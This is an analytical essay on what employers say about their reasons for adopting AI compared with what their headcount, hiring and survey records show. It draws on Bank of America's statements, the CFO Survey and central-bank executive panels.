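# Why companies say they adopt AI, and what their records show

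## Stated motives, revealed motives and the sources for each

Since chatbots that write fluent text became widely available at the end of 2022, employers have brought artificial intelligence (AI) into many kinds of office work. Governments and economists want to know how this affects jobs, and one way to find out is to ask employers. Statistical offices and central banks ask in surveys, investors and journalists ask chief executives, and some labour departments ask on official forms. Most employers answer that they want productivity or growth, not a smaller workforce. How credible that answer is depends on its audience and on whether the employer's later records match it.

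Bank of America is a useful case because its executives have discussed AI often and with different audiences. Around the end of 2025 its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told a television interviewer what he would say to the bank's 210,000 employees about AI: "You don't have to worry." Less than four months later he told investors that shedding jobs had helped the bank's profits, according to *Job cuts driven by AI are rising on Wall Street* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. In AlphaStreet's *Bank of America Corporation Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), he says that staff numbers had fallen by about 1,070 since the end of the year through attrition, meaning that the bank did not replace everyone who left, and attributes this to eliminated work and new technology, including AI. By 30 June the bank had 211,304 employees, 1% fewer than a year before, according to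 Morningstar's *Bank of America's stock reverses premarket decline*. In July Moynihan was still presenting the tools as help for the staff, telling investors that they let relationship managers prepare "more thoroughly" for client meetings (CIO Dive, 2026).

These statements can all be true. Moynihan said that the bank has to hire about 1,300 people a month to stay level. That is 3,900 a quarter, so a fall of 1,070 implies that it hired roughly 2,800. It could have done that without dismissing anyone, though it may also have dismissed some people. The reassurance did not extend to the people who lost out, who were mostly applicants for about a thousand posts that the bank chose not to fill.

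### The terms

A stated motive is a reason, such as helping staff prepare for meetings, that an employer gives for adopting AI in a survey, an announcement or an official form. A revealed motive is a reason an observer infers from whom the employer hires, lets go or does not replace, and from what it buys.

Labour-saving use of AI means producing the same output with fewer hours of paid work. Augmentation means helping existing workers do more or better work. "Productivity" as a stated motive covers both, because productivity is output divided by hours. If a team of 100 people closes 1,000 cases a week and a tool raises its productivity by 25%, the firm can keep all 100 and close 1,250 cases, or close the same 1,000 cases with 80 people. The Stack's *Bank of America CEO says AI "saves" 2,000 coding jobs* reports that the bank has 18,000 developers and that, by CEO Moynihan's estimate, AI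 coding tools save about 2,000 people's worth of work. The estimate would be the same whether the bank used that saving to produce more software or to shrink the department.

Displacement is the loss of jobs or hiring that would have existed without the AI, whether through layoffs or through posts left unfilled. Labour-saving use does not necessarily cause it. If productivity grows by a fraction *a* and output by a fraction *g*, the hours of work a firm needs change by a factor of (1 + *g*)/(1 + *a*), so jobs shrink only where output grows more slowly than productivity. *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), explains that cheaper production can raise employment when customers respond by buying much more, and that new kinds of task can offset the old ones. It contrasts self-checkout machines, which readily replace cashiers, with autopilots,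 which make pilots more valuable. Augmentation can also displace workers. In the example above, if only 1,000 cases a week come in, a tool that the firm bought purely to help its staff still leaves 20 of them without work.

Attribution is the claim that AI caused a particular change in jobs or output. It is hard because, like the definition of displacement, it depends on what would have happened otherwise. For Bank of America there are at least two defensible views. Moynihan told analysts that the shrinkage was "not a new trend", since the bank had more employees in 2007, before it bought Merrill Lynch and Countrywide, than it has now. If that trend had simply continued, staff numbers might have fallen by about as much without generative AI. But the bank's revenue grew by about 15% in the year to mid-2026, and a business growing at that rate would ordinarily hire. By that benchmark, the displacement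 is larger than the 1% fall in headcount.

The bank's accounts do not show how much AI contributed. Its finance chief, Alastair Borthwick, pointed to the efficiency ratio, which is expenses divided by revenue and which fell from about 62% to 59% over the year. Estrada (2026) observes in *Bank of America's AI bet is starting to pay off* that this leaves open how to separate AI's contribution from interest income and ordinary cost control. Expenses rose by 8.4%, and the ratio improved because revenue rose faster, in a quarter when investment banking fees went up by 50% and trading revenue by 33%, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Bank of America Corp Earnings Call* (2026). A good year in the markets would have improved the ratio even without AI.

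Larger samples help, but it can be hard to tell from them whether a staffing change led a firm to adopt AI or resulted from it. Lee (2026) points out in *Position*, a paper on predicting AI's effect on work, that firms deploy AI where they expect the highest returns, and that labour shortages and rising wages can also prompt the investment. A firm that cannot find clerks may buy AI software to do their work. Its records will show both AI and unfilled posts, although the unfilled posts came first.

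### Reading motives from conduct

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could study consumers by looking at what they buy, without measuring the satisfaction that goods give them, which nobody can observe. If a shopper chooses basket *x* at prices *p* when basket *y* would have cost no more (*p*·*x* ≥ *p*·*y*), the choice reveals a preference for *x* over *y*. A consistent shopper will not later choose *y* when *x* is also within the budget. Economists contrast this evidence with stated preferences, which they collect by asking people.

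An employer's preferences are harder to infer from its choices than a shopper's are. An economist studying a shopper knows the prices and so knows which baskets the shopper turned down, but someone studying a bank sees the headcount it chose and not the plans it rejected. More seriously, a purchase shows which option the buyer preferred but not why. Someone who buys the cheaper loaf may be short of money or may like the taste. Demand theory needs only the preference, but a study of motives also needs the reason for it.

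The same action can fit several motives. In December 2022, Bank of America was also planning to shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled, the method Moynihan described in 2026. Fortune (2022) reported that the reason was an expected economic downturn.

Records can still make some explanations less likely. A downturn does not explain the posts lost in 2026 well, since revenue was growing in every part of the bank. Moynihan also said the posts had come out of "operational process and managers", while the bank went on adding relationship managers. Labour-saving use of AI in the back office would produce that pattern, but online banking had already been producing it for two decades. Comparing headcount by function with the date each tool went live might separate those two explanations. Even then, the comparison would show how the tools changed the work more clearly than why the bank's managers approved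 them.

### Three questions in one

Arguments about AI and jobs often go wrong because people treat three questions as one: why a firm adopted AI, how it expects AI to affect jobs, and how AI has affected them.

An employer can say without contradiction that it adopted AI for productivity and that it expects AI to reduce its headcount, because the first statement describes the intentions of whoever approved the purchase and the second is a forecast. Moynihan more or less said both. The Stack reports that, alongside his remarks about helping staff, he said he expected headcount to fall in 2026. A survey limited to reasons for adoption would record the productivity motive and miss the forecast.

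Managers know their own reasons for adopting AI, but they have no special insight into its effects, because they have never seen their firm in the same year without it.

Forecasts can also reduce employment directly. CFO Brew quotes one observer who called it a "live experiment" when employers hold off hiring and review the decision each month. Even if the tool proves useless, jobs will have gone unfilled because of what managers believed about AI. This counts as displacement even though AI has not saved any labour. Ma (2026) describes a similar mismatch in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, where most executives report no gain so far but some are cutting jobs anyway.

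### Who sees the answer

Moynihan reassured employees but told investors about eliminated work. Since a speaker can emphasise different things to different audiences, it makes sense to sort the evidence by audience.

| Source | Who supplies it | Who sees it | What it is best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central-bank executive panels | Finance chiefs and other senior executives | The panel's staff; the public sees totals | Motives and expectations |
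| Statistical-office surveys | Whoever at the firm fills in the form | Officials under a duty of confidentiality; the public sees totals | Whether firms use AI, and for what |
| Commercial polls | Executives whom the pollster can reach | The pollster, and its customers in summary | Expectations |
| Layoff announcements | Chief executives and press offices | Staff, investors, journalists and politicians | The reason the firm wants people to hear |
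| Legal notices | Personnel and legal departments | Labour departments, local officials and the workers affected, then often the public | Size and date of large layoffs |
| Payroll and vacancy data | Payroll clerks and recruiters | Tax and social-insurance offices; job seekers | What happened to jobs |
| Accounts | Finance departments, with auditors checking | Investors and regulators | Costs, staff numbers and spending |

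Central banks and statistical agencies both survey firms. The Bank of England runs the Decision Maker Panel, and the US Census Bureau runs the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Executives have little to gain from trying to impress readers in these surveys, because readers can't link an answer to a firm. Their answers can still be wrong for other reasons, such as not knowing. Lee notes that official surveys also suffer from falling response rates, little detail on what workers do all day, and long delays before publication.

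Commercial polls are quicker, but it helps to check what else the pollster sells. Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies* also promotes the publisher's benchmark report. The publisher benefits from a striking result, though that doesn't prove bias.

As evidence of motive, legal notices fall between surveys and press releases. Federal or state law requires US employers above a certain size to give advance notice of a mass layoff, known as a WARN notice. Until recently the forms had little to do with technology, and New York is unusual in having added a checkbox about it. Attrition never triggers a notice, so the fall in staff that Moynihan described would not appear in this source.

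Unlike survey respondents, clerks who submit payroll records to the tax office are not asked about AI. They therefore have no reason to shade the figures with AI in mind, but the figures also don't show a firm's motives. Vacancy data are a little less reliable, because a firm can leave an advertisement up after it has stopped hiring. Private datasets on work and AI use are more detailed and available sooner, but Lee warns that companies collect them for business purposes, so the coverage may be selective and outsiders struggle to validate it. The most promising approach is record linkage, which joins a firm's survey answers to administrative data on the same firm so that a researcher can compare what the employer said in private with what happened to its payroll.

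### Three readings of the evidence

Employers' answers and employers' records do not always match, and there are three main ways to read the gap.

One reading is that the surveys are roughly right. Most firms want AI for productivity, few have used it to cut staff, and the alarm comes from a few conspicuous cases. CFO Brew reports an analysis in which job cuts resulting directly from AI productivity gains made up about 1% of layoffs in 2025, and most of those in the second half of the year were at two companies. This is compatible with a poll in which nearly a third of companies report AI-driven cuts, because the poll's figure is a share of companies, not of layoffs. A third of companies could each have cut a few jobs and still account for a tiny share of all layoffs. If this reading is correct, firms that report no effect on staffing should hire and shrink at about the same rate as similar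 firms without AI.

Surveys may understate labour-saving aims. Charlie Scharf, chief executive of Wells Fargo, said in December 2025 that most other bank chiefs expect lower headcount and are "afraid to say it". He has been blunter than most, and his own bank's headcount fell by 8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to McMurray in *Wells Fargo is "immensely bullish" on AI... kind of*. But such a fall is not necessarily due to AI. Banking Dive puts the bank's drop since mid-2020 at about 25%, and that period began more than two years before the current generation of AI tools.

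Vague labels may hide some of AI's effect on jobs. Fortune's commentary *The AI efficiency illusion* (2025) compares about 55,000 job cuts that US companies explicitly blamed on AI through November 2025 with more than 128,000 that they called restructuring. It also cites expert estimates that automation influenced over 150,000 cuts, but that figure is a judgement about the reasons behind the cuts, and nobody has counted it. If vague labels do hide some of the effect, firms that mention only productivity should still shed staff, or stop hiring, faster than comparable firms, mostly in the jobs their AI tools can do.

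The remaining possibility is that firms exaggerate AI's role. DigiconAsia reports a technology investor's view that AI makes a better public explanation than shareholder pressure or cost-cutting. Critics call this exaggeration AI washing, which here means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. Consultants in the same article reply that some leaders do see large enough productivity gains to manage with fewer people. Where exaggeration is the main explanation, we would expect firms that blame AI to have spent little on it, or to have cut the same sorts of jobs as struggling competitors that never mentioned it.

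These readings are more compatible than they seem, since an employer can play AI down to its staff and play it up to its shareholders. The 1% figure, for instance, fits accurate surveys and exaggerated announcements equally well. It matters which reading holds for each source, and to what extent.

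## What employers say when asked why they use AI

Executives have less need to persuade an audience in a confidential survey than on an earnings call. The most detailed private answers about AI come from the CFO Survey, which Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run each quarter among US chief financial officers (CFOs) and other senior finance executives. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analyses 734 replies to questions on AI that were added to the survey in late 2025. The executives rated efficiency as their main reason for investing in AI and put cutting labour costs near the bottom. Yet 44% named roles that AI had replaced or would replace, and large firms expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% in 2026.

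### How the CFO Survey asked

The *Internet Appendix* by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) reports that 602 of the survey panel's roughly 2,500 members replied between 11 November and 8 December 2025. That is 24% of the panel, or 45% of the members who had answered at least once in the previous two years. The team collected another 132 replies by mid-January from Duke alumni and companies that belong to Nasdaq or Financial Executives International, a professional body.

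The median firm had 118 employees, and only 22% had 500 or more, the researchers' cutoff for a large firm. An unweighted average therefore describes a firm of about a hundred people better than it describes a bank with 211,000.

The researchers asked about motives only at firms that had spent money on AI in the previous twelve months. These were about 59% of the sample, and most had spent modestly. Respondents were asked to "rate the importance of the following possible motivations", with nine listed and a box for others. They rated each on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important", which the researchers scored from 0 to 4. The average scores were as follows.

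| Motive for investing in AI | All firms | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving production efficiency | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Better decisions and management | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Improving labour productivity | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Reaching or serving customers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Developing or improving products | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Developing workforce skills | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Reducing labour costs | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
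| Reducing other costs | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Upgrading equipment or digital systems | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Cutting labour costs ranks low, but a score of 2 means "moderately important", so it is still a motive for many firms. At large firms it scores about the same as product development.

The options at the top are also broader than their names suggest. The examples printed under production efficiency included "automating or optimizing internal processes", and the form defined labour productivity as more revenue or output per worker. A CFO who wants to close the monthly accounts with six clerks instead of ten could honestly rate efficiency as extremely important and labour costs as only slightly important, if speed was the original reason for the project. That answer would look like augmentation even though the project would leave four clerks surplus.

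### Roles replaced and jobs lost

The survey also asked respondents to describe, in open text and over any time period, the roles of employees "that were (or you expect to be) replaced by AI tools". Half wrote that there were none, 6% were unsure, and 44% described at least some replacement. The wording implies that somebody is being replaced, which may have drawn out examples that a yes-or-no question would have missed, though half the respondents rejected that premise.

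This question also went to firms that had not spent on AI, so the 44% and the motive ratings describe different groups. In the Richmond Fed podcast interview *What CFOs Say About AI Adoption* (2026), Sonya Waddell, one of the paper's authors, said that some of the reported replacement came from firms that were not investing.

Respondents also described roles that AI would enhance, and the researchers calculated the ratio of replacement to enhancement mentions for each occupation. The ratio was about 2 for office and administrative jobs and about 0.6 for computing jobs. Management had one of the lowest ratios, 0.14, though the respondents were managers themselves.

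In a separate question, respondents estimated how AI would affect total employment over the next twelve months by choosing a band, such as a decrease of 1 to 5%. The researchers replaced each band with its midpoint. They would get an average fall of 0.7% if 77 of every 100 large firms chose "little to no change" and the other 23 chose the smallest decrease. The bands are coarse for a big employer. If a bank with 211,000 staff expected to lose 1,900 posts to AI, or 0.9%, its CFO could accurately choose "little to no change", which counts as zero.

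The 0.7% figure is a forecast for 2026. For 2025, large firms reported almost no effect on employment, and small firms expected a very small increase in 2026. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), the team's March summary, put the large-firm decline at 0.8%, before the May revision. After weighting the answers to match the US economy, the researchers estimated that AI would remove about 502,000 jobs in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from about 262,000 to 741,000. That is less than 0.4% of the workforce. They describe the estimate as consistent with other work, including a survey of executives in four countries.

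Expected job losses are small even though 44% of firms named replaced roles, partly because a role can disappear without the firm getting smaller if the firm moves people or hires elsewhere. Firms that named replaced roles expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.55% in 2026, while the others expected a rise of 0.22%. Another reason is that these forecasts cover only 2026, while the question about roles also allowed for changes after 2028. Executives expected the share of staff in routine clerical work to fall by 0.8 percentage points in 2026 and by 2.2 points by 2028.

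Other pressures on hiring were much larger. Two survey rounds later, in May and June 2026, CFOs expected full-time employment at their own firms to grow by 3.6% over the year (median 1.7%), according to the Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026). More firms were laying people off than in the previous quarter, and 57% of firms laying off workers or leaving posts unfilled gave uncertain demand as a reason.

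### Whether the motives predict anything

Firms' stated motives for using AI are related to what they expect from it, which suggests the motives are more than polite answers. Baslandze and colleagues recorded whether firms rated each motive very or extremely important, then ran a regression on eight of the nine motives at once (all but labour productivity), comparing firms within the same broad sector. Firms that stressed labour costs expected AI's effect on their employment in 2026 to be 1.0 percentage point lower than other firms did (standard error 0.4). Stressing new products or customers made no reliable difference.

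Firms that stressed production efficiency also expected worse employment outcomes, by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.3. They expected the clerical share of their workforce to fall by 1.5 points more in 2026 than other firms did. The labour-cost motive had no statistically reliable link to the clerical share, so stressing efficiency was a better predictor of expected clerical losses.

The test is weaker than it looks because the same person gave both answers in one sitting. Someone who has just rated cutting labour costs as extremely important may forecast a smaller workforce to be consistent. A gloomy or excitable executive may give strong answers to every question. Either tendency would produce a correlation even if the firm's motives had no effect on its later hiring.

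The link also appears only in the forecasts. Executives' estimates of AI's effect on employment in 2025 were only 0.1 points lower at firms that stressed labour costs, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Cuts may take time to follow from motives, but testing that would require surveying the same firms again. Even for 2026, motives and sectors together explain only about 6% of the variation between firms.

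The researchers have evidence that the panel generally forecasts well. They compared firms' year-ahead forecasts of revenue, prices, unit costs and wages with what the same firms later reported, and the industry averages matched closely. The comparison did not include employment. The forecast that matters here is of how much employment will change because of AI, and there is no later figure to compare it with.

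### Productivity and headcount are linked by arithmetic

The team's March summary has a section headed "Productivity improvement — not cost reduction". That heading treats the two as alternatives, and many surveys do the same in their lists of options. But a firm can use higher productivity either to grow or to shrink, like the team in the earlier example that closes 1,000 cases a week. For output per worker, the relationship is

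growth in output per worker = growth in output − growth in employment.

This is a close approximation for small percentage changes and exact for changes in logarithms. Baslandze and colleagues write the logarithmic form as Δln(*Y*/*L*) = Δln *Y* − Δln *L*, where *Y* is output and *L* is employment.

On average, the executives expected AI to raise output per worker by 3.0% in 2026. A firm of 1,000 people that achieved this would need about 971 of them (2.9% fewer) if sales stayed flat, and all 1,000 only if sales grew by 3%. The number of workers it needs depends on its sales forecast, which the question about motives doesn't cover.

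If sales stayed flat, the median firm in the sample, with 118 employees, would need three or four fewer people. It could make that reduction by not replacing a few people who leave, and nobody involved would have to see this as a decision to cut staff.

### Why the executives' numbers do not add up

The survey asked executives how much AI had raised output per worker and, separately, how it had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the employment change from the revenue change gives an implied figure for productivity growth, which can be compared with the executives' direct estimates.

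| Average effect of AI on output per worker | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As executives reported it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by their revenue and employment answers | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Small firms expected AI to raise output per worker by about 3% in 2026 and revenue by about 1.8%. If revenue tracks output, employment would have to fall by about 1.2% for both to happen, but these firms expected it to rise slightly. Large firms gave similar figures for output per worker and revenue but expected employment to fall by 0.7%, so their answers are more consistent.

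Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason is delay. John Graham, the Duke finance professor who directs the survey, gave an example in the Richmond Fed interview. A company might spend the first half of 2026 training its staff, make more in the second half, and sell the extra output in 2027. Similarly, computers spread through offices in the 1980s and 1990s well before they showed up in productivity statistics. The gains that executives reported for 2025 are about the same size as the gains implied for 2026, which fits a one-year lag.

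That match is less persuasive because the implied 2026 figure is itself a forecast by the same people. The gap is also 1.2 points in both years, so it has not started to close. If delay is the explanation, implied growth for 2027 should be near 3%, which a repeat of the survey could test.

Executives may also mean something wider by productivity than sales per worker. The researchers suggest that respondents have in mind smoother workflows and quicker tasks. A team that writes its weekly report in half the time has become more productive in that sense without adding to revenue. Respondents may also be optimistic, a possibility the researchers list among the limits of survey data. Lower prices are another possible explanation, because a firm that passes its savings on to customers can produce more per worker without earning more per worker.

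The gap could also close through lower employment. If the reported productivity gains are real but the extra sales do not come, firms will have more labour than they need, and employment will fall. The survey's small employment effects would then be an early sign of that fall. We cannot tell from the 2025 answers whether this will happen or whether, more hopefully, revenue will catch up.

Some evidence suggests that growth is the main motive for adopting AI at the typical firm, while cutting costs matters more where most people work. Forecasts from firms that stressed new products or better customer service implied productivity gains in 2026 about one percentage point higher than those of other firms. Firms that stressed labour costs did not differ reliably from the rest. But when the researchers weighted firms by employment, so that large ones counted for more, stressing labour costs was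 associated with implied gains 2.2 points higher. Part of that difference arises by definition, because forecasting fewer staff raises implied productivity.

### Surveys that asked about automation

In a Richmond Fed survey of firms in its district (Maryland, Virginia, the Carolinas, Washington, D.C., and most of West Virginia), a much higher share, about 45%, cited reducing staff or labour costs as a reason for using AI. Bloomberg Law's *Nearly Half of Firms Using AI Say Goal Is to Cut Staffing* (2024) dates the survey to June 2024, and Tech.co's *Nearly Half of US Firms Hope to Reduce Staff By Using AI* gives more of the answers. Respondents could choose several reasons, and 85% chose faster or better output. Over the following two years, 46% planned to automate to reduce staff. This ranked fourth, after better business processes (75%) and more or better output from employees (57% each).

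Both headlines are about AI, but the question was about automation of any kind since January 2022. Kosakow and Waddell (2026) report in *Firms and Artificial Intelligence* that only 16% of firms in the same June 2024 survey had automated any task with AI in the previous two years, while Tech.co puts the share that had automated something at 46%. So at most about a third of the automating firms had used AI to do it. The 45% should be a share of automating firms, since only they would have had reasons to give, and if so it amounts to about a fifth of all respondents.

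In an interview published by the Richmond Fed (2024), Waddell said that firms answering questions about AI were often really talking about automating tasks. The survey's June 2024 form therefore defined AI as "computer systems capable of performing tasks that historically only a human could do". This definition helps, but it could be read broadly enough to include a pocket calculator.

In December 2025 the Richmond Fed asked firms in its district how important various factors were in their adoption of AI. Firms cited efficiency and productivity much more often than lower labour costs. Kosakow and Waddell also found that firms using AI were no more likely than others to report a fall in employment in the past month or to expect one in the next six. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would miss small cuts, and most firms in the region report steady employment whether or not they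 use AI.

In June 2024 the CFO Survey asked roughly 450 executives why their firms had automated tasks that employees used to do. The Richmond Fed's *U.S. Companies Ramp Up Automation and AI as Inflation Persists* (2024) reports that 58% gave product quality, 49% more output, 47% lower labour costs and 33% substituting for workers. Automation that takes over employees' tasks probably can't lower labour costs without substituting for workers at least a little, yet the share who gave substitution was 14 points lower. The Richmond Fed's results page for the same round (2024) reports that nearly 88% gave better business processes as their main motivation. If each firm could give only one main motivation, as that wording suggests, this figure came from a different question, because the four earlier percentages add up to 187% and firms must have been able to give several reasons.

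In an earlier round of the survey, apparently from the start of 2024, the top reason was instead saving money, which "dwarfed all other reasons", according to Employee Benefit News' *Most employers are adopting automation to save money*. The full headline adds that firms were not doing it to replace workers, but the article's first sentence says they were adopting automation to replace labour. CFOs are unlikely to have changed their minds so much within a few months, so a change in the question's wording or list of options seems a better guess.

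### Wider surveys and second-hand answers

De Lima, Johnston and Malin discuss two surveys by S&P Global, a financial data company. In one, its technology research unit, 451 Research, asked organisations about the objectives of their AI projects, and 64% chose process efficiency, 59% employee productivity and 24% headcount reduction. The options overlap, as the identity would lead us to expect, and 24% is a large share for an option as blunt as "headcount reduction".

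A special edition of the Purchasing Managers' Index survey, a regular poll of businesses in many countries, measures AI's effect on jobs as a net balance: the percentage of firms reporting that AI had increased their staff, minus the percentage reporting that it had reduced them. The global balance was −5 points for the past year and −2 for the year ahead. The balance counts firms, not jobs, and −5 could mean that 10% of firms added staff and 15% cut staff, or that none added staff and 5% cut staff.

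Large companies were again the most pessimistic. Their balance was −8 for the past year and −13 for the year ahead, while small firms expected +3 and medium-sized firms +2. The CFO Survey found the same split by size, though it used different questions and a US sample. Waddell attributes the split to large firms dividing work into narrower jobs, which are easier to automate entirely, and to their bigger wage bills, which give them more reason to automate.

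De Lima and colleagues warn against attributing big companies' shrinking workforces to AI. In January 2026, 83% of the companies in the S&P Global 1200 share index had fewer employees than a year before. A net balance of −8 on AI is far too small to account for that.

Goldman Sachs asked more than 100 of its investment bankers how their clients were using AI. According to Fortune (2025), 47% said their clients mostly used it to raise productivity and revenue, and about a fifth said mostly to cut costs. The figure for clients actively cutting staff because of AI was 11%. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, described a "clear skew" towards productivity and revenue in Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025).

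It is unclear what the 11% is a share of. Fortune applies it to the bankers' clients and Axios to "companies surveyed", though Goldman surveyed bankers. A bigger problem is that the survey separates productivity and revenue from costs, so a client that produces the same output with fewer people could fit either category. Bankers also hear about AI mostly from clients who are raising money or planning deals, and such clients would rather talk about growth.

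### How the format changes the answer

What employers say about labour costs as a reason for using AI depends partly on the type of question. Suppose 100 firms all regard efficiency as very important and lower labour costs as moderately important. If asked for their single main reason, none will name labour costs. If asked to tick every reason that applies, all 100 may tick labour costs. If asked to rate each reason, they will give labour costs 2 out of 4 and efficiency 3.

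The real surveys differ in date, sample and subject as well as format, so we can't attribute the gaps between them to format alone. Their results still roughly match what the example predicts.

| Format | Example | Labour-saving answer | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one | CFO poll in PYMNTS | Not among the top three reasons | Hides every motive but the strongest |
| Tick all that apply | Tech.co, on the Richmond Fed's automation survey | 45% | Counts minor and major motives alike |
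| Rate importance | CFO Survey, late 2025 | 2.0 out of 4 | An average hides the minority with strong views |
| Open text | CFO Survey, late 2025 | 44% name replaced roles | Depends on the prompt and on how researchers sort the replies |
| Someone else's judgement | Goldman's bankers, in Fortune | A fifth of bankers say mostly costs | Forces mixed motives into one box |

PYMNTS's *34% of CFOs Say Productivity Is the Top Reason for AI Adoption* reports a poll in which CFOs each picked one top reason. Higher output was chosen by 34%, staying competitive by 24% and better decisions by 19%. The other 23% covers all remaining reasons, so at most 23% chose cutting costs. In the same poll, 47% of the CFOs expected AI to reduce headcount, which the figures for top reasons don't show.

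Ratings avoid that problem by letting a firm report several motives of different strengths, and researchers can relate each rating to the firm's other answers, as Baslandze and colleagues did. But ratings have no fixed unit, so one CFO's "very important" may be another's "moderately".

Open-text questions let respondents mention things the survey didn't list, and they produced the most concrete evidence in the CFO Survey, including references to data entry and call centres. They also require more interpretation by the people who read the answers. When a firm described the same occupation as both replaced and enhanced, Baslandze and colleagues counted it as replaced, reasoning that replacement signals falling demand for that work. Four research assistants sorted the answers by hand. Graham said the team had first tried to get AI to do it, and "it didn't work very well".

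## Who answers the survey and what they know

An employer's answer also depends on who fills in the form. Suppose an insurer buys an AI tool for its claims team. The chief executive knows of a plan to run the team with fewer people in two years. The finance chief knows the cost of the licences and this year's wage bill. The personnel manager knows that recruiters withdrew four job advertisements in the spring, though perhaps not why. The team's manager knows that half the staff use the tool daily and the rest have gone back to the old templates. A claims handler knows that a letter now takes ten minutes to write instead of thirty, and that checking it takes another ten.

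Most surveys collect only one reply per firm, but people at the same firm can honestly give different answers. When asked whether AI has changed the number of employees, the chief executive might say "not yet", the personnel manager "possibly" and the claims handler "no, we're as busy as ever".

Management researchers call a person who answers for a whole organisation a key informant. *Conducting Interorganizational Research Using Key Informants* (1993), by Nirmalya Kumar, Louis Stern and James Anderson, discusses two difficulties with the method. Researchers have to find someone who knows the subject well enough to report on it, and informants from the same organisation often disagree. A senior title doesn't guarantee knowledge of every topic, so it helps to check what informants know about each one. AI's effect on jobs is hard to survey this way because the people who plan headcount are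 rarely the people who use the tools.

### Verified executives and impostors

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used four existing business panels, three of them run by central banks.

Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta recruit executives for the US panel by telephone and verify their identities before sending them online forms. A University of Nottingham team telephones firms for the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel. Neither panel pays its members. Yotzov and colleagues think executives take part to share their views, to keep up a relationship with the central bank and to see the results.

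Paid surveys attract people who claim a job they don't have. Yotzov and colleagues cite Jesse Chandler and Gabriele Paolacci's *Lie for a Dime* (2017), which estimates that impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of narrow groups. The share can be that high even if nearly everyone on the panel is honest. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 panel members are senior executives, and 4% of the other 990 pretend to be. The survey would then include 10 executives and about 40 impostors. An impostor has no firm to report on and may base their answers on the news, which has covered AI heavily.

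Verification confirms a respondent's job but not what they know. In the UK panel, 64% of respondents are finance chiefs, 14% are chief executives and 15% are other senior managers. The typical UK respondent therefore sees the payroll every month but may never have watched an employee use the AI software. About 30% of US respondents are not in senior management.

Surveys of senior people can still give very different results. Madhyamam's *99% of CEOs expect AI to cause job cuts within two years* reports a 2026 survey by Mercer, a consulting firm, of 825 top executives and 1,650 personnel leaders. Of the executives, 99% expected at least some job losses from AI. In the four panels, only 26% of firms expected AI to lower their employment over three years. Wording may explain much of the difference, since Yotzov and colleagues asked about the total number of employees, and a firm can lose some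 jobs to AI without shrinking.

### What the executives reported

Respondents estimated AI's effect on headcount and on sales per employee by choosing one of five bands. The researchers counted "no impact" as zero, a change of less than 5% as 2.5%, and a change of more than 5% as 7.5%.

| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
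| No effect on employment, past three years | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | Over 90% |
| Average effect on employment, past three years | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% | 0.00% |
| Expected effect on employment, next three years | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% | −0.68% |
| Average effect on sales per employee, past three years | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% | +0.29% |
| Expected effect on sales per employee, next three years | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% | +1.44% |

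Two figures are in circulation for the share of firms reporting no effect. Yotzov and colleagues first put it at "more than 80 percent", the figure given in an abstract of the study that an Atlanta Fed listing carried in July 2026. Both figures include firms that don't use AI and could hardly report an effect. If 69% of firms use AI and just under 10% report a change in employment, roughly one user in seven has noticed an increase or a decrease.

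The average forecast depends heavily on a minority of firms. The roughly 18% that expected a small fall in employment contribute 0.45 points to the average, and the 8% that expected a large fall contribute 0.6 points. Firms weren't asked how large a fall they expected. If those in the second group had in mind a 10% cut instead of the assumed 7.5%, the average expected fall would be about 0.9%.

The 0.7% average also weights each country by its number of responses, so Germany counts for more than the US. Yotzov and colleagues translate that average into about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. But the American forecast of 1.2% would mean 1.9 million fewer jobs in the US alone, out of roughly 160 million. Weighting countries by employment would give a larger total.

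Among 2,793 UK firms, executives at larger firms expected AI to have a more negative effect on employment, as in the CFO Survey. After controlling for industry, pay and several other factors, an executive at a firm ten times larger expected an effect about 0.5 points more negative.

### What the validation tests

Yotzov and colleagues argue that their panels can be trusted because the panels have a good record on sales and employment. They compare about ten years of panel data with official statistics for the US and UK, and the two move together through the pandemic and the recovery. However, they adjusted the panel series to have the same mean and variance as the official ones before charting them. The match therefore shows that the panels capture the timing of booms and slumps, but not that they get the average growth rate right, because the adjustment makes the averages equal.

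The second check, which is closer to what we need, compares executives' forecasts with what happened. Once a quarter, executives forecast their own firm's sales and employment growth for the coming year. Firms that expected more growth did grow more, and the fitted lines have slopes of about 0.5. If one executive forecast growth ten points higher than another's, the first firm grew about five points faster on average. Forecasts that were right on average at every level would give a slope of 1. The executives know a good deal about where their firms are heading, but their forecasts exaggerate the differences between firms. Each dot on the charts averages many firms, so the charts don't show how far individual forecasts missed.

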